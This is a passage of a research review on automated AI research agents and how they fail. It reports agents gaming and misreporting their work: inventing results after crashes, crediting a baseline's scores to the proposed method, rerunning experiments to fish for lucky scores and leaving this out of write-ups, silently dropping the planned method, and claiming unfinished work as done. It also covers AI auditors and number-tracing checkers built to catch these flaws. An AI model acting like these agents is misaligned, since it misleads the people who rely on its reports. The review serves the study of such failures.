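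| Attempt | What it tried | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| MARL-1 | Teach game-playing agents to develop a shared code with unfamiliar partners | Failed during coding, with only a skeleton of the method and an outdated game library |
| WM-1 | Combine a search through possible actions with a model that predicts uncertain outcomes | Ran a simpler method on a test too easy to show a difference |
| WM-2 | Train a model of an environment to preserve an image's meaning instead of its exact pixels | Ran with a baseline that did not work |
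| AS-1 | Detect attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules from inconsistencies in its answers | The detector failed, and a paper explaining why was accepted at a conference for AI-written research |

Trehan and Chopra use the term "implementation drift" for a gradual move from the planned method to an easier one, as happened in WM-1. The plan was to train a predictive model together with a tree search, which looks ahead through many sequences of actions. Claude Code wrote a search that handled one situation at a time, but the training program sent it many at once. After the agent dealt with the resulting errors, training was so slow that it completed less than 1 percent of the steps in an hour and hit the computing service's time limit. The agent treated the delay as a fault in the method and replaced the tree search with actor-critic learning, a standard technique in which one network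 chooses actions and another estimates how good they are.

The new version ran and still trained its parts together, but it no longer included the search that was central to the idea. An evaluation agent noticed that the method's name no longer fit. The test was also uninformative. In a simple game about crossing a frozen lake, both the new method and the baseline avoided every accident, so no version of the method could have done better than the baseline.

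In WM-2, the instructions mentioned "modern ML practices", and the agent took this as a reason to rewrite the baseline, the established system Dreamer, in a different programming framework. The rewritten version received zeros in place of the real rewards, so the part that judges actions had nothing to learn. Another line of code blocked the new training signal from reaching the part it was meant to improve. The baseline performed 95 percent below its published level, but the agent went ahead with the comparison.

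Drift is one of six failure modes that Trehan and Chopra identify. Agents also fell back on habits from their training data. In MARL-1, the coding model kept returning to the outdated library, even after unrelated errors. Over long projects, the agents lost track of earlier decisions and settings. They declared success when results were plainly broken. They lacked practical knowledge of the field. For example, the plan for WM-2 used a fixed set of recorded data for a system that has to learn while it acts. They also showed poor judgment about experiments, such as running WM-1 with only one random starting point.

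AS-1 succeeded partly because people picked it for being easy to carry out, as it required data analysis and no complicated new network. Even so, a person had to point out faulty outputs that the agents had missed. Four projects with 2025 models cannot show how common each failure is, and Trehan and Chopra did not measure how well their remedies worked. One remedy was to have the agent write and test its code as a separate task before running the experiment, which gives people or other agents a chance to notice drift early.

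### Four flaws under controlled conditions

Case studies like these cannot easily separate one cause from another, so in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) built an artificial task and changed one thing at a time. A hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determined whether each row of colored shapes was accepted. Because the task was new, models could not have memorized the answers. They tested two open-source systems on it, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, both of which can run a project from plan to paper.

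**Choice of benchmark.** Researchers can make a method look good by testing it on easy data. Luo and colleagues asked each system to choose four of 20 data sets, which spanned five levels of difficulty and were listed in random order under meaningless names. The only clue to difficulty was the best previous score on each data set. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist-v2 took 47 percent of its choices from the easiest level, compared with 18 percent when it could not see the scores. The experiment does not show whether it was looking for easy data or just favoring high numbers.

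**Data leakage.** To find out whether the systems trained on the test answers, Luo and colleagues reversed 20 or 30 percent of the test labels. A program that had learned the true rule perfectly would get all of those items "wrong", so a system that hadn't seen the test labels should not score much above 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist-v2 exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs, with three perfect scores, and Agent Laboratory narrowly exceeded it in one. The systems had used only part of the data or created their own, sometimes without mentioning it in the paper, but neither had looked at the test answers. Many other runs scored poorly. Five of Agent Laboratory's test scores were within half a point of the 50 percent that guessing would achieve.

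**Misuse of metrics.** Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one that gave more weight to items with many shapes and one that gave more weight to items with many colors:

weighted accuracy = Σ (weight × correct) ÷ Σ weight

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Luo and colleagues then mislabeled some of the test items so that one measure came out lower than the other. A system that cherry-picked results would report only the higher one. Agent Laboratory instead chose based on the order of the measures in its instructions. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was lower. The AI Scientist-v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, often substituting a measure of its own. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate cherry-picking, but a reader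 of the systems' papers could not have known how arbitrary the choices were.

**Selection after the fact.** A test set is meant for a final check, and it no longer serves that purpose if a system uses the test scores to decide which experiment to report. Suppose five equally good methods have a true accuracy of 70 percent and each takes an independent test of 100 items. The highest of the five scores will be about 5 points too high on average, by luck alone. To check whether the systems choose experiments by their test scores, Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments, ranked by their results on the training and validation data (a separate portion meant for choosing between methods). They then reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else unchanged.

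| Experiment selected | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist-v2, original scores | The AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the shift. This is the clearest of the four flaws, and it comes from the design of the systems, which show test results to the component that picks the winner. Hiding the test set until the end would remove the flaw. However, Luo and colleagues studied only two systems, with models available by August 2025.

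They also measured how well an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these flaws. For each flaw, they gave it 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. They first gave it only the paper from each project, and then the run logs and code as well.

| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% |
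| Misuse of metrics | 49% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70% |
| Overall | 51% | 74% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as random guessing. With full access, it did much better, but still missed 22 percent of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the others. At those rates, if only one project in ten had a flaw, more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false alarms. The test may also overstate the auditor's accuracy, because Luo and colleagues planted some of the flaws by hand.

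## Why do agents' papers claim more than the work shows?

An auditor needs the run logs because a paper is only the agent's account of its experiments, and it often makes the work look better than it was. An agent can report a result that no experiment produced, attach a real number to the wrong experiment, report only its best run, or draw a broader conclusion than its evidence supports. A check that catches one of these problems can miss the others.

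### Four kinds of overstatement

The best-known figure for invented results comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did the experiments for ten of them, and in eight the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. The execution logs show that when a program crashed or a software package was missing, the agent tended to generate plausible numbers instead of reporting the failure. It did so even when told not to fabricate results. Human reviewers caught some cases because the numbers made no sense, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have been near 0.5.

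Chen, Xiong and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to favor output that looks complete over output that is correct. Later papers cite their result, eight cases in ten tasks, as a rate of about 80 percent, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. The researchers also chose the ten tasks by hand, an AI judge identified the eight cases, and the model dates from early 2025.

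A misattributed number is harder to notice than an invented one, because it comes from a real experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper in which an agent credited its proposed method with a fidelity of 0.9992. Fidelity measures how close a quantum state is to the intended one, and 1 is perfect. The value was in the agent's files, but it was the baseline's score.

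Selective reporting can make a paper misleading even when every number in it is accurate. In InnovationEval, an evaluation by David Owen of the research group Epoch AI, two agents each had 3,000 hours on specialized chips to invent a technique for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a language model after its initial training. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made little progress and turned to repeating nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely.

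Both agents' transcripts show that they understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", or saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye compared the results with a human-designed technique that neither model had seen. By a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human technique's improvement. This fell to 15 percent when they counted only the legitimate part of the method and compared scores after similar training times. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both write-ups also presented the techniques as new and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

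This was a single task, and Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents meant to cheat or were confused.

An agent can also report its numbers correctly and conclude too much from them. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave coding agents a simulation of a light detector in ice and asked whether the arrival times of photons could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. One agent chose the spread of arrival times as its measure and defended it in general terms. Muons produced a spread 2 to 4 nanoseconds wider at 20 and 25 meters from the detector, but at 10 meters the two spreads were about the same, so the measure could not separate the particles there. The agent also justified its choice with a supposed spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own data gave 6.73 for muons at 10 meters.

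To test the same agent's honesty, Eulig had planted a false statement about electrons in its instructions. The agent rejected the statement because its data showed the opposite, but it did not scrutinize its own explanation as closely. Eulig found that in 4 of 20 attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two other models, the result held up under the conditions the agent had tested, but the explanation contradicted the agent's data or went beyond those conditions. Repeating the analysis with one condition changed was enough to expose the over-general claims. The numbers are small and come from one physics problem, but they show that an agent's honesty on one point doesn't reliably indicate how honest the rest of its paper is.

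### Fifteen problems set by scientists

*Into the Unknown*, from October 2026, is the largest test of how often current agents overstate their results in full papers on real scientific problems. None of the studies above shows this. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers, on topics ranging from quantum computing to plasma physics. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. For each one, a scientist also stated what a paper would have to achieve. An AI model turned these statements into task descriptions and grading criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits to them.

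Hidden requirements and a shortage of time cannot explain the agents' failures. The task description stated every condition in advance, including the rule that each number in the paper must trace to an entry in the run logs. The agents had as much time as they wanted and up to five rounds to review and improve their work. They also had internet access and the original paper with its code and data.

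A paper had to meet three conditions:

- **Integrity:** it contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims.
- **Completeness:** the paper, code and records include everything the task required.
- **Sufficiency:** the work reaches the standard that the scientist set.

GPT-6-Astra served as the AI judge and graded every submission four times, reading the code and logs as well as the paper. A paper met a condition only if it passed every criterion under it. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 met all three conditions. Only 21 passed the integrity check, one was complete, and none reached the scientist's standard. The 114 integrity failures break down as follows, and one paper can appear in several rows:

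| Type of integrity failure | Papers |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Test data used during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Results typed into the code and presented as computed | 2 |

The agents differed greatly. In the next table, the last column combines the criteria for completeness and sufficiency.

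| Agent | Papers passing the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Other criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
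| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

Better research did not always come with more accurate reporting. Claude Opus 5 met far more of the scientific criteria than DeepSeek's model, but fewer of the integrity criteria. Its successor, Opus 5.5, improved on both, and by much more on integrity. It therefore seems that newer model versions can reduce the problem, although even GPT-6-Astra failed the integrity check on four papers.

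Run length does not appear to explain the errors, though longer runs might be expected to leave messier records. Papers that passed the integrity check came from shorter runs, with a median of 2.3 hours against 9.2 for the failures, but the agents that report badly also happen to be slow. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the relationship disappeared once they accounted for which agent wrote the paper and on which problem.

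### How a check of 41 runs missed four

The researchers behind *Into the Unknown* also read the step-by-step records, or trajectories, of 64 submissions to see how the agents went wrong. They found three recurring habits, often in the same trajectory:

| Habit | Trajectories (of 64) |
|---|---|
| Lenient self-checking: the agent accepts a limited check as proof that the whole task is done, or accepts a result despite contrary evidence | 58 |
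| Insufficient backtracking: the agent notices an unmet requirement but documents it or settles for less instead of fixing it | 34 |
| Scope reduction: the agent does fewer experiments or an easier comparison than the task required, without permission | 21 |

One of Claude Fable 5's projects shows how lenient self-checking leads to a false claim. The agent planned to test four families of kernels (mathematical functions used in its method) at two settings, 6 and 7. When it wrote the program that launched the experiments, it included those families only at setting 7. It then wrote a second program to confirm that every run had finished. That program took its list of runs from the launcher, so it calculated:

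completion = finished runs on the launcher's list ÷ all runs on the launcher's list

The checker found 41 out of 41 outputs. It could not flag the four runs at setting 6 as missing because they had never been on its list. If the 41 listed runs were all part of the plan, the correct result was 41 out of 45. The agent reused the checker in later reviews and trusted it each time, so more rounds of review did not help. Checking against a list copied from the original plan would have revealed the gap at once.

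Insufficient backtracking does not always lead to overstatement. GPT-5.6-Sol developed a method that beat the baseline in one test but did worse when fitted to the full data set. It also missed its efficiency target and did worse on three further materials. The project failed, but after many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged these results and focused the paper on them. Reducing a project's scope does not always lead to overstatement either. Running fewer experiments than planned is a common compromise in research, and it leads to a false claim only when the paper still describes the original plan.

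The audit may not cover GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the two agents that met the most criteria. Its 64 trajectories are a random sample from 105 submissions, not from all 135, and 105 is exactly how many seven of the nine agents would produce. An analysis of running times also uses 105 submissions, and it names GPT-5.6-Sol as the only agent with papers that passed the integrity check, which is not true of the full set. Both analyses were therefore probably done before the two agents were added, although *Into the Unknown* describes the audited sample as spanning all nine. If the audit did leave them out, its result of 58 out of 64 is weak evidence about them.

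### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

A verdict that a number contradicts the evidence leaves open whether the agent made the number up or copied it from the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used the published files from *Into the Unknown* to find out. They took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and looked for the source of each. After they set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, 211 reported results remained:

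| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 158 |
| In the files, but from the wrong source | 47 |
| Not in the available files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89 percent) were misattributed. The sample included many easy-to-trace numbers by design, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81 percent. The agent did not necessarily invent even the six missing numbers, since some came from earlier literature and it may have calculated others without saving them.

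The misattributed numbers had several recurring causes:

| What the agent reported | Where the value came from |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for its proposed method | The standard deviation of a different ablation |
| An average over three runs with different random starting points | A single run, or a different measure of error |
| An error of 0.144 for a control experiment | A different arm of the study |
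| A multiplier of 1.57 for the cost of a quantum circuit | A line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

Searching the agent's files for each number in a paper can catch invented numbers, but it misses most misattributed ones, because those are in the files. It also misses some invented numbers, because a large project contains so many values that almost any number turns up somewhere. One agent reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in its files, but the best match was a configuration setting. In the labeled samples, a simple search accepted between 87 and 95 percent of the unsupported numbers.

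Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that looks at the words around a number as well as its value. It first finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number, leaving out bulk data. It then compares the words near the number in the paper, *C*, with the words that label the entry, *E*:

score = |C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The top of the fraction counts the words they share, and the bottom lowers the score of long, generic labels that overlap with everything. The checker then repeats the process with ten decoy values close to the reported one. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the reported number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

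In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of "0.8749 bits" for half of a chain. The files contained 0.87487 under a label with the words "half", "chain", "entropy" and "bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the number. The best match for 0.1000 scored 0.11 and failed.

Of the two tests, the comparison of words provides most of the protection against misattribution, while the decoys catch wrong values that happen to sit near a plausible label. With the decoys added, the checker certified 1.3 percent of deliberately wrong values, down from 18.9 percent.

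The checker is usually right when it certifies a number, but it leaves most numbers undecided. Human labelers confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, a precision of 92 percent. After correction for the sampling, it certified only 23 percent of reported results. People traced 57 percent of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72 percent in the other, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error. The checker also does not assess the quality of the experiment itself.

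The language model Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labelers, had the opposite weakness to the checker. It recognized 95 percent of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Combining the two worked best. On numbers not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents generate their papers from the result files instead of retyping the values. That would remove much of the misattribution, provided the agent selects the right entry. It would not address selective reporting or over-general conclusions.

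### How firm is the figure of 114?

The finding that most unsupported numbers are misattributed affects how the 114 failures should be described more than how many there are, because a paper that gives the new method the baseline's score misleads its readers whether the agent invented the score or misplaced it. But it would be wrong to call the 114 papers fabricated. Alfaqeeh and colleagues went through the judge's 2,376 integrity verdicts and found that papers failed 52 percent of the criteria on whether paper and code agree, 38 percent of those on whether numbers are traceable, and only 1 percent of those on results typed directly into the code.

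Some of the failures are fairly minor. One paper described 400 rounds of training where the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten random starting points where the agent had used nine. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical agent did the work and then attributed some of the results to the wrong experiment. The numbers they labeled support this well, but their sample left out whole numbers and claims made only in words, so it cannot explain the 68 papers with false claims of completed work, some of which come closer to invention.

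The integrity check was strict, but this made little difference in practice. A paper failed if it missed any one of about 18 criteria, so an agent with an independent 95 percent chance of meeting each criterion would pass only about 40 percent of the time (0.95¹⁸). Even if meeting 90 percent of the criteria were enough, 31 papers would pass and 104 would still fail, including every paper from the six weakest agents.

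The choice of judge matters more. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed six. Claude passed seven of the 24 papers that the official judge had failed, and failed one of the six that the official judge had passed. If those rates held for all 135 papers, Claude would fail about 84, compared with the official judge's 114. This is only a rough estimate because the sample is small, and nobody has settled which judge was right where they disagreed.

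Human experts checked the official judge, but mainly on matters other than integrity. The scientists read three AI papers on each problem and commented on whether they met the goal, what a reviewer would criticize and how good the science was. The judge agreed with all 41 comments on whether the papers met the goal, and with about 80 percent of the reviewers' criticisms that its criteria covered. This is good support for the finding that no paper reached the scientists' standard. The figure of 114 has much less human confirmation, because none of the questions asked directly about integrity.

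GPT-6-Astra also had a conflict of interest, because it graded its own papers, and it ranked them first. But the second judge, which came from Anthropic, also found the fewest integrity failures in OpenAI's papers. It was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The checker, which uses no language model, also scored OpenAI's agents highest. Across the 99 submissions it could process, it certified 76 percent of GPT-6-Astra's numbers and 63 percent of GPT-5.6-Sol's, compared with 8 to 17 percent for the other agents.

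Claude Opus 5.5 was among those others, with 14 percent, although the official judge rated its integrity about as highly as Sol's. The judge applied only two or three criteria on traceable numbers to each paper, so it may have checked only the headline results. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of Opus 5.5's uncertified numbers by hand, they could trace some, but others were in none of its files. The judge may therefore have been too lenient with some papers, even if it was too harsh with others.

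## Why do agents persist with a failing approach?

An agent can report its results accurately and still spend days on a design that cannot answer its question. In just over half of the trajectories audited in *Into the Unknown*, an agent left a known problem unfixed. Two shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues provide the closest look at how this happens. Their agents had the time and money to start again and had received dozens of reviews rating their papers too weak.

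### Two unpublished papers, six days each

The first question came from a paper on the personas of language models, the stable patterns in how a model behaves. The question was whether personas can be treated as positions in a space of traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second question came from a paper on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. This question called for a detector that uses something specific to this type of model to warn when new data make the model less accurate, before anyone knows the right answers.

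The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at a promising approach and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different developers. It had $3,000 of model credit, additional credit for GPUs, its own virtual computer and full web access. It could check its spending and remaining time at any moment and hand work to subagents, which start with a fresh context.

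Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times. They repaired a fault in the scaffold, asked for more readable versions of both papers, and extended the original five-day deadline by a day because the agents' own reviews still recommended rejection. The original authors then graded the papers on the NeurIPS review form:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
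| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

### How early the agents dropped their best ideas

The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results and stopped exploring after five hours without testing the other two. It had aimed to show that changing a trait also changes behavior that the training did not target. An early test found no such effect, so the agent dropped this goal and spent its computing time showing that the negative result held for other models.

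The agent's reviewing subagent gave the first draft 3 out of 10. The agent ran the stronger experiments that the review required, and one of them, a fair comparison with a rival method, overturned the paper's main claim. The agent declared the paper finished anyway, although its own grade for the paper was below "Weak Accept". It used the extra day for a nine-hour test of one new method, which failed. By the end, it had spent just over a third of its model credit.

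The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. More than 100 hours remained before the original deadline, but it never tried a fundamentally different solution. It instead argued that no detector of the required kind could beat simpler methods. Ten rounds of review and revision followed, and each ended in a "Weak Reject". The agent submitted its final version with two hours left and 59 percent of its credit unspent.

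Both agents started with their most ambitious idea and tested it on small, synthetic or hand-picked data. This order is risky because if a quick test has only a 30 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the agent will reject a good idea 70 percent of the time. An agent that works down its list this way ends up with its least interesting idea.

### What the logs show about the causes

Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes. The first is poor judgment about what a publishable result requires. The Personas agent picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "verbose", and measured each mainly by counting words from a list. This method may be circular, because training a model on cheerful text makes it use more cheerful words whether or not its persona has changed in any deeper way. The TabPFN agent concluded from a handful of failed signals that no useful signal existed.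 Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

The second is a lack of creative problem solving once the first ideas had failed. The agents could have redesigned a weak experiment or reframed the question, but each time they discarded a hypothesis, they replaced it with a narrower one. The third is ineffective backtracking. Both agents reran experiments and corrected errors, but neither abandoned its project and started over. They could have given a subagent the original question with no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely did, even though they routinely used subagents for other jobs.

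The fourth reason is poor awareness of resources. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected its work again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing how long research takes, and so don't recognize that they can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

The last is instruction drift. The agents at first acknowledged the rules on exploration time but later ignored them. They had been told to get a paid review from the strongest reviewing tool, but only one did. Both final papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. Long projects overflow a model's working memory, so the scaffold has to compress earlier material, and instructions can get lost.

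The team did not fully agree on these labels. Some members attributed the second failure to "epistemic lock-in", an inability to leave an established line of thought, rather than to a lack of creativity.

### Why criticism led to caveats

Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It could see only the finished paper and a review form, but it found many of the faults that the experts later raised:

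| Paper | Expert's criticism | The agent's own final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits look hand-picked | The traits are "the friendliest possible case" |
| Personas | The word-count measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
| TabPFN | A few failed signals do not prove that none exist | Six failed statistics do not establish "no advantage" |
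| TabPFN | The agent rebuilt a rival method although its code was public | Beating a rebuilt version is weaker than beating the released code |

The agents mostly responded to reviewers' criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which answered it in a limited sense. If a reviewer objects that six failed statistics cannot support a general conclusion, an agent can either run a better study or claim less, and claiming less takes only minutes. After enough rounds of review, the paper makes no false claims but reports little. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, found it so heavily hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

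The reviews also listed fatal problems alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports, even though the other reviewers were much more critical.

Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about both. We therefore can't conclude from these two cases that AI models can already recognize good research and only need to learn how to produce it. The agents' reviewer was also too lenient, usually returning a "Weak Reject" where the experts saw a clear reject.

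### What the agents did well

The agents did all the engineering except for fixing one scaffold bug. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about likely failures expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. The graders were impressed by the literature reviews and found that the opening hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa also highlighted the unexpected finding that a model trained on the style of harmful answers adopted that style without giving seriously harmful answers.

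Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the model's outputs or the code. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every case before it reached the final draft. When the TabPFN agent got a result that seemed to reverse its negative finding, it checked the statistics and found an error. The agents gave up attractive claims too easily, although seven of the 11 collaborators had expected selective reporting. Their persistence was therefore not an attempt to protect a result they liked.

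### How well the finding stands up

Both papers required original empirical work, and agents may do better on questions that call for small improvements to known methods. The case studies cover only two papers, so they are more useful for showing how a failure unfolds than for estimating how often it happens.

The graders were not blind and are also co-authors of the evaluation. Africa's side comment that the agent's paper missed the point of the original suggests that the original approach influenced the grading. But the agents' own reviews made many of the same criticisms, and the page limits are objective. Outside experts can judge one of the papers themselves, but Kirgis and colleagues are withholding the other and its detailed logs until the original paper is public.

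The team's views are another possible source of bias. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), an essay on the study, two of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for their position on self-improving AI. The paper states their view that runaway progress from AI that automates AI research is unlikely to come soon. They recruited collaborators with other views and surveyed 12 before sharing any results. The median estimate of an agent's chance of earning at least a "Weak Accept" was 30 percent, so rejection did not surprise the wider group either.

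The instructions also required a paper and gave the agents no way to abstain. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this may have pushed the TabPFN agent toward writing up a negative result. This requirement doesn't explain why the agent stopped looking for a solution with more than 100 hours left. The unspent budgets also weaken the objection that six days was too short, and so do the graders' criticisms, which were mainly about the choice of experiments, not their number.

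The scaffold is harder to rule out as a cause. A conflict between OpenClaw and Anthropic's models crashed sessions, and each repair restarted the agent with a short summary and a pointer to its files, so the agent lost some of its accumulated context. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, yet the two runs failed in similar ways.

To test this further, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. Whenever the agent stopped early, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the paper, then sent the agent back to work. This agent found a real data set in which conditions had changed, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no novel contribution. It also misjudged its budget in the opposite direction from the first agent.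 It spent the $3,000 in just over two days and left only a few hundred dollars of it for writing.

The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the problem, although the original authors' scores cover only the first two papers. The choice of models may matter more by now, since both have successors that met far more of the scientific criteria in *Into the Unknown*. Nobody has reported a shadow evaluation of these successors.

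### Agents that ignore their own evidence

Much larger studies have found related behavior. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Science News describes the work in *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* In one task, an agent had a limited amount of a simulated solution and had to identify the metal ions in it by adding chemicals, heating it and watching for color changes.

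A language model labeled each step in a sample of the runs as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief, and then linked the steps that depended on each other. Its labels agreed with those of human experts about 96 percent of the time on 25 runs. The links show whether an agent ever used what it had found:

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
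| Ignored a result it had gathered | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| Revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

According to Science News, the sample contained 619 tasks, and the agent ignored evidence at least once in 68 percent of them. The rate was highest, at 82 percent, in routine tasks with a known procedure, where ignoring a result may do little harm. It was still 60 percent in tasks that depend on testing hypotheses.

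Ríos-García and colleagues blame the model. In their statistical analysis of which runs succeeded, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5 percent. But a factor's share depends on how much the researchers vary it:

scaffold's share = variance due to the scaffolds tested ÷ total explained variance

The study compared only two simple scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the model wrote its requests to use tools. Neither forced the agent to respond to a failed test. Because the two were so similar, the small share attributed to the scaffold cannot show that a very different one would make no difference. The percentages in the table also come from only one of the scaffolds, because the other did not record the model's reasoning.

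A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the model is at fault. Ríos-García and colleagues started some agents partway through a successful earlier run. One or two good steps were enough to improve results in routine tasks, but in harder tasks the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

The three models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, but the problem has not disappeared. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested agents on biological data, then withdrew or reversed the evidence. Agents built on Claude models averaged 95 percent accuracy on the ordinary questions, but 41 percent on a measure that also considers whether the answer depends on the evidence. They responded more to reversed evidence when they could not see the gene names. This suggests that one cause of persistence may be that an agent lets its prior assumptions about a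 gene override the result, even when it is able to analyze the data correctly.

### Flaws that agents find and leave in place

Fei and colleagues examined a collection of runs called AutoResearchEval. Its 100 tasks span seven scientific fields, and 70 of them are open-ended, with no target score that an agent could use to measure its progress. They sorted the failures into 45 patterns. In the most common one, which occurred in 82.5 percent of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the work without fixing it.

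In one run, an agent compared how well a simple model and a neural network predicted the energy needed to heat and cool a building. The simple model's error was 22.4 percent lower. But the network explained less than 8 percent of the variation in the data, and the agent had noted that over 60 percent was typical. In its own review, the agent called the comparison "uninterpretable", yet the paper's abstract opened with the 22.4 percent figure. Retraining the network or adding a simple baseline would have taken very little work.

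Another agent had to solve six problems, and its score was the average of its results on all six. After four attempts the results were:

(0.93 + 0.50 − 2.38 + 0.50 + 0.38 − 12.1) ÷ 6 ≈ −2.03

The agent correctly identified the score of −12.1 as the main problem, tried once more to improve it and failed. It then switched to an easier problem and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79, which added only 0.07 to the average. Halving the deficit on the worst problem would have added about 1.

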